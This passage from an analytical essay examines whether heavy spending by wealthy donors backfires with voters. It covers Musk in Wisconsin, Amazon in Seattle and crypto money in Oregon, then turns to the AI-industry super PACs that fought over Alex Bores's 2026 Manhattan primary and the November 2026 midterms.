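Several people who know the state well blamed Musk for the loss. The political scientist Julia Azari told Wisconsin Watch (2025) that much of it came from "resentment about Musk coming in from on high". Jim Hazelton, a 68-year-old veteran in Eau Claire, had planned not to vote, but he voted for Crawford after Trump and Musk, whom he called a "pushy billionaire", got involved (Iron Mountain Daily News, *Susan Crawford wins Wisconsin Supreme Court seat*, 2025).

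But a ten-point loss was not unusual for a conservative in a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Crawford, the liberal candidate, won 55.0 percent of the vote in 2025. Liberal candidates won 55.7 percent in 2018, 55.2 in 2020 and 55.4 in 2023, and lost narrowly in 2019. Marquette Law School's *The 2025 Election Might be Wisconsin's New April "Normal"* (2025) gives these figures and concludes that the result can be explained without voters changing their minds.

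The number of votes changed much more than the percentages did. Charles Franklin, who runs Marquette's poll, said in a television interview transcribed by Crooks and Liars (2025), a partisan blog, that the Republican vote rose by about 245,000 and the Democratic vote by about 280,000 between the 2023 and 2025 races. Crawford therefore got about 53 percent of the additional votes. That was slightly less than the liberal share in 2023, so the liberal percentage slipped even though the lead grew by about 35,000 votes. If Musk had caused the whole increase in turnout, he would have added those 35,000 votes to Crawford's lead, or about 1.5 percent of the total vote. That effect is small enough to fit both of Franklin's assessments, that Musk "barely moved the vote margins at all" and, as he told Reuters, that Musk's net impact was "a bit negative".

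Musk cannot have caused all of it, since control of the court was at stake and Trump had also endorsed Schimel. The 2023 election also may not be a good guide to how 2025 would have gone without him. According to Marquette's analysis, of Wisconsin's 3.4 million voters, the million most likely to vote lean most strongly Democratic and the million least likely to vote lean Republican. Turnout rose from 40 percent of the state's adults in 2023 to half in 2025, which should have helped Schimel, but he gained almost nothing. Musk may be what offset the advantage, though anger at Trump's first months in office would have had the same effect.

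Split Ticket's *How Democrats Won Wisconsin In 2025* tried to separate the effect of turnout from that of people changing their votes. Split Ticket compared each precinct's swing since November 2024 with its turnout and usual politics, then estimated how it would have voted if turnout had matched November's. By this estimate, the people who voted in April had backed Kamala Harris by 7 points, although Trump had carried the state by about 1. So roughly 7 points of Crawford's 10-point margin came from who turned out, and 3 from people voting differently. For Wisconsin's 2022 elections, the same method almost exactly matched an independent estimate of the electorate.

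This makes a large source penalty unlikely among people who would have voted anyway. Counter-mobilisation is harder to rule out, because its effect would be included in the 7 points. Split Ticket attributes most of those points to educated, politically engaged people who vote in every election and now lean Democratic, and before election day it had expected them to give Democrats an advantage. But the method doesn't separate habitual voters from people like Hazelton, who voted because of Musk.

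The best comparison is with the race for state superintendent of schools on the same ballot, which the Republican-backed candidate, Brittany Kinser, lost by 53 to 47 percent, according to Wisconsin Watch (2025). Schimel lost by four points more. Nearly 200,000 people skipped the superintendent race, but they would have had to favour Crawford by about three to one to explain the gap by themselves. Musk may explain it, but so may abortion, which was an issue for the court but not for a schools official. Two Milwaukee voters interviewed by Capital B, a mother and daughter, cited both. The comparison could also understate Musk's effect, because any Democrats who turned out to vote against him could have hurt Kinser too.

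A year later, conservatives ran a low-profile campaign in another Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and their candidate, Maria Lazar, lost by 20 points. The race cost less than $10 million, according to FOX6 News' *County results provide insight on Chris Taylor's Wisconsin Supreme Court win* (2026). A poll two weeks before the vote found that only 12 percent of respondents had heard or read a lot about the race. Urban Milwaukee's *Republicans Hit Bottom in Supreme Court Race* (2026) describes the low profile as a deliberate Republican strategy.

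| Compared with | Liberal lead in that race | Musk's effect on Schimel's margin, if nothing else differed | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same court, 2023 | 11 points | +1 point | Trump was not president, and fewer people voted |
| Superintendent, same ballot | 6 points | −4 points | Other candidates, and abortion was not at issue |
| Same court, 2026 | 20 points | +10 points | Control of the court was not at stake, turnout fell by over a third, and the liberal raised five times as much as her opponent |

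The 2026 figure surely far overstates how much Musk helped, because a smaller electorate favours liberals and Trump's party had another year to become unpopular. Even so, it is evidence against the view that Schimel would have done as well without a billionaire. Bill McCoshen, a Republican consultant, told WPR that Schimel would probably have lost by 15 points without Musk's $20 million. He also thought that the $1 million cheques had offended most voters and motivated Democrats more than Republicans. Both could be true, since Musk's canvassers and advertisements may have gained votes while his personal appearances lost them. A less conspicuous donor with the same money might have helped Schimel more.

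One popular piece of evidence for a backlash is unconvincing because it ignores the statewide swing. Fortune (2025) reported that Crawford had larger margins in places where America PAC had been active, such as Sauk County, which she was carrying by 10 points after Trump had won it by less than 2. The county swung nearly 12 points, but the whole state swung almost 11.

### Resentment of wealth, or of Musk

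Wisconsin voters had more reasons to object to Musk than to most donors. Hazelton complained that "he's cutting everything". Only 41 percent of Wisconsinites viewed Musk favourably in Franklin's poll that March. His company Tesla was also suing to overturn a state law that stops carmakers from owning dealerships, and the case could reach the court whose election he was trying to influence. A voter could therefore oppose him as an official, a litigant or an outsider without objecting to his wealth.

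Rich people also helped Crawford. The Illinois governor JB Pritzker gave the Wisconsin Democratic Party $1.5 million, the financier George Soros gave $1 million and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $250,000, according to the ABA Journal. These sums were much smaller than Musk's, and the donors stayed in the background, though Musk tried to make an issue of Soros after the vote. If voters penalized billionaires' money in general, that didn't stop Crawford from winning.

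The clearest reaction to Musk may have been in donations. Crawford raised $33.7 million, twice as much as the liberal candidate in 2023, and her adviser Sam Roecker told WisPolitics that people gave because they were upset and wanted to fight back. Her campaign had an interest in saying this, and liberal candidates for the court were already attracting national money over abortion. But if Musk accounted for even half of the $17 million increase, that would be $8.5 million, about a third of what he spent on the race apart from the giveaway. Money given to Crawford's campaign also bought more airtime than the same amount spent by an outside group, because television stations charge candidates less. The two sides spent almost the same amount overall, but Crawford spent $24.6 million on television and Schimel's own campaign spent $12.2 million.

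Musk's camp counted this as a success. A person familiar with his thinking told reporters that he had made the Democrats "empty their coffers", according to NBC Boston. That would have weakened the Democrats if they could have used the money elsewhere, but not if it came from people who gave only because they were angry at Musk.

A review of the defeat commissioned by the state Republican Party concluded that the party needed more out-of-state donors, that they should favour direct gifts to the party and its candidates, and that outside groups should "reinforce, rather than overshadow" the campaign's message, according to WisPolitics. Wisconsin lets people give unlimited sums to parties, which can pass unlimited sums to candidates. The party's remedy for an unpopular donor was thus to make donors less visible, which would weaken a backlash without reducing how much rich people spend.

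### Amazon in Seattle

Late in Seattle's 2019 city council election, with seven seats at stake, Amazon gave $1 million to the Chamber of Commerce's PAC, bringing its total to nearly $1.5 million. The company had clashed with the council the year before over a tax on large employers, which the council passed and then repealed. National newspapers covered the donation, and Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren commented on it. Crosscut's *The story behind Amazon's failed $1 million bid to swing Seattle's election* (2019), based on interviews with ten people on the business side, reports that the chamber's tracking polls showed that most voters knew about the money and that support for the chamber's candidates fell steeply after the donation became linked to them.

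Only two of the chamber's seven candidates won, and organised labour had also supported one of them. But the chamber had forecast near-certain losses in two districts and rated a third as leaning against it. It lost all three, plus two it had rated as leaning its way, so a backlash might explain two of the five losses. It also nearly lost a seat it had considered fairly safe.

One of the two seats was held by Kshama Sawant, a socialist and Amazon's best-known critic on the council. She trailed by eight points on election night but finished with nearly 52 percent. Her comeback may not have been a rejection of Amazon, because KUOW reported that she had also come back from nine points behind in 2013. Seattle votes by post, and ballots counted late had favoured her before. But her opponent, Egan Orion, thought Amazon's money had hurt him. He complained of "the shadow of Amazon hanging over me"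 and called its support "completely unnecessary", The Week reported.

Amazon's last million dollars is the most convincing case of a donation that lost more votes than it won. It arrived so late that the chamber's PAC finished the election with almost $200,000 unspent. The advertising it paid for can't have won many votes, but voters heard about the full sum. The election was also officially nonpartisan, and Amazon's allies included mainstream Democrats, so voters had little partisan reason to excuse the donor.

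The evidence still has weaknesses. The polls are private, and the people who described them were blaming Amazon for an election they had lost. It is also unclear whether support fell among voters who had heard about the donation on their own or among respondents who had just learned of it from the pollster. If they learned of it from the pollster, the poll was a message test like those in earlier sections. The defeat also did Amazon little harm on the council itself, whose progressive balance hardly changed, according to The Business Standard's *Amazon's $1.5 million political gambit backfires in Seattle City Council election*.

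### A crypto fortune in Oregon

Carrick Flynn lost a nine-way Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon in 2022. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent $11.4 million to support him, more than any single PAC had ever spent on a candidate in a House primary. Because so little was known about Flynn, attention turned to his donor. OPB (2022), the state's public broadcaster, wrote that nearly everyone was wondering why Bankman-Fried cared so much about him. A rival candidate filed an FEC complaint accusing the two men of illegal coordination. Flynn's spokesman told Michigan Public (2022) that they had never met and that the connection was a shared interest in preparing for pandemics.

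Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Total spending on his behalf came to about $14 million, or more than $1,200 for each vote he received, as Willamette Week (2022) calculated. That terrible price doesn't mean that the money lost him votes. Flynn had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, had annoyed environmentalists and had never tried to meet the mayor of the district's largest city. Without the advertising, most voters would never have heard of him, and he would probably have won far fewer than the nearly 12,000 votes those figures imply.

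Towards the end of the campaign, additional spending may have started to lose the super PAC's candidate votes. In the last days the super PAC spent more than $800,000 attacking Salinas, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). Voters already suspicious of Bankman-Fried might well have resented that, but no published poll or vote count isolates the effect.

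Bankman-Fried was also able to put money into the race without his name on it, even though he was notorious there. A new super PAC called Justice Unites Us, whose stated mission was to support Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. It disclosed the spending in April but didn't have to reveal until after the primary that Protect Our Future had supplied the money, as Willamette Week reported.

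### A donor whose candidate won anyway

Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York tried to use a donor's money against his opponent in the 2024 Democratic primary, but lost by 58 to 42 percent. The super PAC of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC spent $14.5 million to defeat him, a record for a single group in such a race, and Bowman attacked AIPAC constantly. At a rally, Sanders told supporters that the election would decide whether "the billionaire class" controlled the government, according to TAG24's *Jamaal Bowman loses to George Latimer in New York primary*. Turnout more than doubled from 2022.

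Voters who shared AIPAC's views on Israel had no reason to hold its support against Bowman's opponent, George Latimer, and may have liked him better for it. The district was suburban and had a large Jewish population, so it probably had many such voters. Others may never have connected the advertisements with Israel because, according to Latin Times, most of the ads were about infrastructure spending and local issues. Latimer was also the elected head of Westchester County, where most of the district's voters lived, so it was hard to present him as a stranger imposed by outsiders.

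AIPAC's spending may not have caused Bowman's defeat, just as Musk's may not have caused Schimel's. JTA's *AIPAC spent more than $14M to unseat Jamaal Bowman* (2024) describes Bowman as already in trouble. New boundaries had raised Westchester's share of the primary vote from 59 percent in 2020 to 94 percent in 2022, and early polls showed him losing. J Street, a more liberal pro-Israel group, had withdrawn its endorsement in January. Representative Jerrold Nadler, a fellow New York Democrat, thought Bowman would have lost even if AIPAC had spent much less. Still, the race shows that a candidate can win comfortably when backed by record spending from a donor whom the other side attacks by name.

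### Why people remember the donors who lost

A list of famous cases makes political money look more likely to backfire than it is. Suppose rich outsiders spend heavily in 100 races, the money has no effect, and their candidates win 50 and lose 50. The donor becomes a lasting story in 20 of the defeats, because "billionaire fails to buy election" is a good headline, but in only 4 of the victories. Someone working from memory would find 24 races and conclude that such donors lose five times out of six.

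The crypto group Fairshake spent heavily against Sherrod Brown in the 2024 Ohio Senate race, and he lost. This is the kind of race people forget, and Fairshake might be better known if Brown had won.

Donors also choose difficult races. Musk had always regarded Wisconsin as an uphill battle, according to a source cited by KION, and Amazon insisted on contesting two districts that its allies had written off. Opponents are selective about which donors they attack. Wisconsin Democrats built a campaign around Musk because polls showed he was unpopular, and would have had little reason to do the same with a donor voters liked or had never heard of. The famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how much an ordinary donor would lose if voters learned his name.

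A fairer test would start before anyone knew the results. Researchers could list every race in which outside spending passed a certain sum, record how many voters had heard of the donor, and compare the outcomes with those of similar races without such a donor. None of the evidence on these four elections comes from such a study. Split Ticket's analysis is the most systematic, but it measures turnout rather than Musk's effect.

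### Pledges to refuse PAC money

The political scientist Nicholas Jenkins (2020), then at the University of California, Riverside, compared Democratic candidates in the 2018 congressional elections who had pledged to refuse money from corporate PACs with those who had not. This approach avoided picking cases by their results, as a search for memorable donors would. If voters punish candidates for taking such money, those who pledged to refuse it should have done better.

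Jenkins found no electoral benefit for candidates who took the pledge. They received less from business, labour and ideological PACs, but more from individuals, including small donors. Some of that extra money came from people with ties to business or ideological interests. Companies' money may therefore have returned in part through their employees and executives, although Jenkins's data show only associations, not whether donors switched routes because of a pledge.

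The comparison has its own weakness because candidates chose whether to take the pledge. Well-known candidates can most easily afford to take it, as WhoWhatWhy notes, which should have made the pledge look more useful than it was. But a candidate facing a hard race might also have taken it to gain an advantage. The pledge often required little sacrifice. Steven Billet, who teaches legislative affairs at George Washington University, compared it to "giving the sleeves out of their vest" in an interview for *Democrats Keep Rejecting Corporate PAC Money. But Is It Just for Show?* (Bach, 2019).

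Jenkins's result is consistent with the experiments in which people preferred candidates who refused PAC money, because many voters in 2018 probably never heard of the pledge. Some Democrats still expect the pledge to win votes. NOTUS's *The Struggle of Being a No-Corporate-PAC-Money Democrat* (2026) cites an analysis in which Data for Progress said that Democrats who take corporate PAC money "perform significantly worse" against Republicans than those who refuse it. The article also reports that refusing the money led one member of Congress to skip committee hearings and meetings to court individual donors.

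### When the backlash becomes law

Mark Zuckerberg's donations in 2020 provoked a reaction that cannot be measured in votes, because the money supported no candidate. Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave roughly $400 million to nonprofits that helped election offices pay for staff, postal voting and protective equipment during the pandemic. Many Republicans called the grants "Zuckerbucks" and believed that they had favoured Democratic cities. Over the next four years, more than two dozen states banned or restricted private funding for running elections. Republican legislators led most of these efforts.

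Wisconsin was one of those states. Its Democratic governor, Tony Evers, vetoed a ban, so the Republican legislature proposed a constitutional amendment, which a governor cannot veto. Voters approved it in April 2024. That summer, Zuckerberg said he did not plan to make similar donations in the 2024 election.

In this case, the reaction did block one use of a very large fortune. One party's legislators could pass a ban wherever they held enough seats, without swing voters abandoning a candidate or much agreement between the parties. But the laws were narrow. Wisconsin's amendment covers money for administering elections, not campaign spending, so it did not apply to the advertisements and canvassing Musk paid for there a year later.

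## AI-industry money in the 2026 primaries

In the 2026 primaries, AI-industry money came from two networks that wanted opposite laws, and each told voters who was paying for the other.

Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025. They modelled it on Fairshake, and the two groups share a strategist, according to Citation Needed. The network wants Congress to pass a single set of AI rules to override stricter state laws. Its money came from very few people. By the end of March 2026, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each and Brockman and his wife Anna $12.5 million each, according to federal filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* puts the amount raised in 2025 alone at more than $125 million.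 The super PAC's filings for that year show only a little over $50 million, so the larger figure probably includes pledges or money for the network's nonprofit.

Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the nonprofit Public First Action to oppose Leading the Future. Public First Action wants states to keep their power to regulate AI until strong federal rules exist. It funds Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Carson denied that the network was Anthropic's tool and told the Associated Press that it had already raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations. Critics suspect that the rules Anthropic favours would also help its business.

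It is unclear how much of the network's money came from Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the network had raised that sum by 30 June, and cited a person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. In September, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put Anthropic's share at half. The company may have given more over the summer, or one of the reports may be wrong. Filings don't show which is true, because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

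### The race in Manhattan

Alex Bores, a 35-year-old member of the New York State Assembly and a former Palantir data scientist, entered the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district in October 2025. Jerrold Nadler, who had held the seat for decades, was retiring. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary effectively chooses its representative.

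Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI companies report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone engineer a new virus. Leading the Future opposed his original bill but later accepted the modified version that became law. On 17 November 2025, before that version was agreed, the network named Bores as its first target and accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation", according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Bores replied that if the companies feared regulation by someone who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves", Common Dreams reported. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) congratulated him the same day on becoming a target.

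He kept using the attacks this way, saying in March that the advertisements were helping voters learn his name (West Side Spirit, *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress*, 2026). He also told voters that he frightened Trump's biggest donors. That claim was useful in a Democratic primary, and it described Brockman and Andreessen fairly accurately.

Other rich people then supported Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million and said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" against candidates who wanted regulation. Several progressive groups set up the Guardrails Alliance PAC, which began by spending $250,000 on advertisements about the AI billionaires who wanted to stop Bores, Wimbish reported in *The American Prospect*.

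His rivals used this help against him. At a debate on 4 June, Micah Lasher, a fellow assembly member, complained that Bores told voters about the AI company trying to defeat him but not about Anthropic or the crypto billionaire. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, accused him of being caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Three of the five commercials during one break in the debate were about Bores, according to *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* (Izaguirre, 2026). In the first, Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The second supported him and used a robotic voice to play an AI super PAC funded by Trump's donors. A network funded by AI investors was attacking a candidate over AI money, and viewers of the debate heard about the donors on both sides.

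Lasher won on 23 June with 38.9 percent of the vote to Bores's 34.9 percent, a lead of about 4,300 votes out of 108,000. Schlossberg came third with 10.9 percent. In his victory speech Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

### Counting the money

Published totals for the race differ a good deal, mainly because much of the money arrived in the last three weeks.

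| Period covered | AI-linked spending against Bores | AI-linked spending for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| To early March | $1.95 million | $0.60 million |
| To 4 June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million |
| Whole primary | $8.15 million | $19.4 million |

The early figures come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, and the June figures come from its tracker. The Verge Today used Transformer's count for the final figures. All the money spent against Bores went through Think Big, so reports agree on a total of about $8 million.

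The total for Bores depends on whose spending is included. Public First's network spent roughly $13 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Citation Needed gives $15.6 million, but that covers all the Democrats the network supported, including Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, for whom it had spent about $1.6 million by April. The $19.4 million figure is for Bores alone but includes spending by Larsen's super PAC and presumably by smaller groups such as Dream NYC. That total is more than five times what Bores's campaign had raised by early June.

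A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, spent another $10 million supporting Lasher, who beat Bores. In total, outside groups spent about $19 million supporting Bores and about $18 million opposing him or supporting Lasher.

Employees of OpenAI gave $57,500 to Bores's campaign and employees of Anthropic gave $186,000, though journalists often called the race a fight between the two companies.

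### Did the attack work?

Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost by four points. NOTUS counted his defeat as one of the network's first victories in a competitive election. The spending could easily have changed the result in a race that close.

Lasher had other advantages, though. Nadler, his former boss, endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*. Governor Kathy Hochul backed him too. Prediction markets already gave him a large lead in early March, when Think Big had spent less than a quarter of its eventual total. He also led among older voters, who usually turn out in large numbers for primaries. An AARP-commissioned Siena poll of likely voters aged 50 and over had him ahead 32 to 21 percent about three weeks before the election.

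Even if the attack did beat Bores, Leading the Future gained very little in policy, because Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause in building data centres. "We win either way," Carson said before the vote. Asked about Bores's loss, Leading the Future's co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who want a national framework for AI, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

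The network may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about this seat. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, argued in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, and that the winning side would use its victory to threaten other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, also saw the spending as a signal, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. If legislators now avoid AI bills for fear of an $8 million campaign against them, the spending succeeded regardless of its effect on Bores's vote.

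Legislators may not draw that lesson, because they can also see that sponsoring an AI law brought Bores $19 million in help and national fame. On the same day in Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race after openly criticising the AI super PACs. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. But he was running for a much smaller office, so his win is weak evidence of how a candidate for Congress would fare against millions of dollars in attack advertisements.

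### From 9 percent to 35

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the attack backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash then brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress.

The published polls support only part of this. The earliest seems to be a Schoen Cooperman Research poll from 4–9 February 2026, which put Bores at 9 percent. That is in single digits, but the poll was taken almost three months after Leading the Future had named him.

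| Date in 2026 | Poll | Bores | Lasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% |
| Late February | Schoen Cooperman, for Leading the Future | 11% | 6% |
| Late February | Public Policy Polling, for Public First Action | 20% | 19% |
| Late February to early March | GQR, for the candidate George Conway | 11% | 11% |
| Mid-March | Hart Research Associates | 19% | 14% |
| Late April | Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% |
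| Mid-May | Emerson College | 20% | 22% |
| 23 June | Result | 34.9% | 38.9% |

The late February polls differ too much for any two of them to show a trend. Each network published a poll that made its own spending look effective. Conway had no stake in the argument about AI, and the memo on his campaign's poll, GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), is consistent with what Leading the Future said about Bores.

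Lasher's rise is the main difficulty for Calvin's argument. He began about as low as Bores and finished higher, although no AI network attacked him. About a third of voters were undecided in February, and Schlossberg and Conway, who started ahead, both faded. Lasher and Bores, both serious local politicians, could have risen as voters made up their minds, even without Think Big.

Still, Lasher had Nadler and Bloomberg behind him, and Bores needed another way to become known. Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) gives some reason to think that he lacked name recognition. Bores had 19 percent overall, but 38 percent to Lasher's 24 among voters familiar with all four main candidates. If familiarity itself won people over, even hostile advertisements might have helped him by making him better known. But voters who know all four candidates in March probably follow politics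 more closely than most, and a state legislator with a detailed AI law may appeal to them more than to other voters.

The timing of the spending also supports Calvin's argument. Up to early March, AI groups spent three times as much against Bores as for him. No poll from those weeks suggests that his support was collapsing, and it may have grown. This period came closest to isolating the effect of the attack, because spending for Bores then grew faster than spending against him and was larger by June.

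But Larsen and Public First say that Leading the Future also provoked much of that support. A spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC told The New Republic, in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, that the group had entered the race because candidates who champion AI safeguards "shouldn't have to stand alone". Such support counts as counter-mobilisation, *m*, in the earlier formula. The traceable money came mostly from rival donors with fortunes of their own, and there is no sign that small donations from resentful voters supplied more than a little of it. A donor can provoke this reaction even when few voters object to him, as long as somebody equally rich does. This check on wealth is much less democratic than the one in the ceiling argument, since it would disappear if AI's billionaires agreed with each other.

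Public First Action says a backlash also drove its fundraising, which brought in $20 million in the last ten days of June. That was too late to help Bores much. The group does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot tell whether the money came from thousands of angry citizens or a few rich donors.

### Did the two sides cancel out?

In mid-May, Emerson College Polling had Lasher at 22 percent and Bores at 20, which gave Bores 48 percent of their combined support. On election day he won 47 percent of their combined vote. Their relative standing barely changed even though, between early June and the vote, AI-linked groups spent about $14 million more supporting Bores and $4 million more opposing him, and Bloomberg's super PAC was supporting Lasher.

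That result depends on one poll with a margin of error of nearly five points. Three other polls in May, all by firms that work for Democrats, had Bores ahead by one to four points. If they were right, he lost ground during the weeks when his allies spent the most. Either way, the polls don't show that the late $14 million helped him.

If AI money for and against Bores did cancel out, each dollar for him achieved less than half as much as a dollar against him. Diminishing returns could explain this, because by June a Manhattan voter had probably seen the same message many times. Bloomberg's money may have offset the rest. Or some voters may have believed Lasher and Think Big's claim that Bores belonged to Anthropic, in which case his allies' spending strengthened his opponents' argument. No published poll compared the votes of people who had heard about either set of donors with the votes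 of those who hadn't, so there is no way to choose between these explanations.

Many voters may not have cared much either way. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found in a survey of more than 6,000 people that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other issue.

### The quieter primaries

AI super PACs had spent more than $50 million on 35 elections by late June, and about half of it went to the Bores race. In most of the other primaries they supported candidates without attacking opponents, and hardly anyone outside those districts noticed.

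| Candidate | Network | Approximate spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober, Texas (Republican) | Leading the Future | $747,000 | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann, Texas (Republican) | Leading the Future | $511,000 | Won |
| Jace Yarbrough, Texas (Republican) | Leading the Future | $130,000 | Won after his run-off opponent withdrew |
| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina (Republican) | Leading the Future | Six figures | Won |
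| Melissa Bean, Illinois (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $1.1 million | Won |
| Joseph Morelle, New York (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $504,000 | Won |
| Yvette Clarke, New York (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $290,000 | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz, Texas (Republican) | Public First Action | $480,000 | Reached a run-off |
| Colin Allred, Texas (Democrat) | Public First Action | $150,000 | Reached a run-off |

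The Texas sums come from The Texas Tribune and the New York sums from Transformer. A fourth Republican supported by Leading the Future in Texas, Tom Sell, led the first round with 40 percent. The network stayed out of that round, then spent $579,000 in the opening weeks of the run-off. In Illinois, it spent the most to support Jesse Jackson Jr., at $1.4 million, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*. Fox News' account of the network's successes there names Bean but not Jackson. The network supplied its own list of victories, so that list is probably more complete than any list of its defeats.

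This run of wins is less impressive than it looks because the network chose candidates who were already likely to win. Morelle and Clarke were sitting members of Congress. In May, Leading the Future announced support for three Trump-backed Senate candidates, in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the groups were trying to elect "kindred spirits" rather than change anybody's mind. The money is most likely to have mattered for Gober, since American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for him in a crowded race for an open seat.

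These primaries show that AI money can help a candidate without causing a visible backlash. Voters who chose Gober and Steinmann had seen ads about Trump, the police and American innovation. Few Americans had heard of Leading the Future, so the net-change formula predicts roughly this outcome whether or not voters would have hated the source.

The network could have treated Bores the same way, with advertisements about housing from a committee nobody knew. Instead it announced him as a target in November, seven months before the vote. If it wanted to frighten other legislators, it had to attack him publicly, because nobody is deterred by an attack they can't trace to the industry. But the publicity also gave Bores his campaign theme and gave his rich allies a reason to spend. By Citation Needed's count in July, the network had spent about $8 million opposing candidates, all of them Democrats,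 roughly the amount it spent on Bores alone. Openly attacking a candidate to deter others therefore seems to carry a risk that quietly supporting friendly candidates does not.

Campaign spending that draws little public attention may still bring influence, and voters can't punish it unless they learn about it. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that candidates usually notice who spends on their behalf, and that politicians in general may fear angering an industry that will spend again.

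### What primary voters did with the information

The experiments described earlier suggested that a donor should hurt a candidate more in a primary, where voters cannot choose by party. Texas, North Carolina and Illinois hardly test this, because so few voters knew who was paying. Manhattan voters were much more likely to know, but they heard about AI money both supporting and opposing Bores. If they discounted Think Big's attacks because of its donors and also thought less of Bores because of his own, the two reactions would have had opposite effects on his support.

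The result partly fits the prediction, because voters chose the leading candidate whom neither AI network had spent money to support. Yet he had $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, a billionaire, so they can't have been rejecting great wealth in general. Bloomberg had been mayor for twelve years, so New Yorkers may have seen him as one of their own and seen the California investors as the kind of outsiders whose money people disliked in the Oxford experiment. They may also have liked his record as mayor, or not minded his money.

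Some of the support for Bores came from donors whom Public First Action did not name. Wood found a 6-point penalty for such support, which would have been enough to decide the race, since Bores would have won if about 2 percent of all voters had switched to him from Lasher. If a third of voters knew about the secret donors and reacted as Wood's participants did, that alone could have lost him those 2 points. But the same donors paid for most of the advertising that helped make him a contender, so he might have finished further behind without them.

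## Musk, crypto and AI money in the November 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026, Elon Musk, the cryptocurrency industry and the AI industry each lost the contested general-election race on which they had spent the most. Musk put more than $445 million into the midterms, more than any other donor, according to *US midterms*, a Bloomberg report syndicated in The Straits Times. About $205 million of it went to Texas, where he supported the Republican Ken Paxton for the Senate, but Paxton lost to the Democrat James Talarico. Crypto super PACs spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won a special election in Ohio two years after losing his old seat there.

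The AI industry spent much less on its losing candidate. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

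Large donors also had successes that night.

| Donor | Contest | Approximate sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Texas, mainly for Paxton | $205–224 million | Paxton lost |
| Crypto super PACs | Ohio Senate, against Brown | $64 million | Brown won |
| Leading the Future and a linked super PAC | South Carolina Senate, for Graham | $4.1–4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Fairshake | Nebraska Senate, for Pete Ricketts | $12–13.5 million | Ricketts won |
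| Leading the Future | Florida governor, for Byron Donalds | Over $2 million | Donalds won |
| Sergey Brin and other very rich Californians | Proposition 40, against a tax on billionaires | Over $375 million raised | The tax appeared to be failing on election night |

Most of the money on the losing side supported Republicans in a very bad year for their party. The defeats are therefore weak evidence of a backlash until we can compare them with the results of similar Republicans who didn't have such donors.

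### Why the published sums differ

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Musk's Texas spending at $224 million rather than $205 million. It describes the money as support for Texas Republicans in general, so its figure may include more races.

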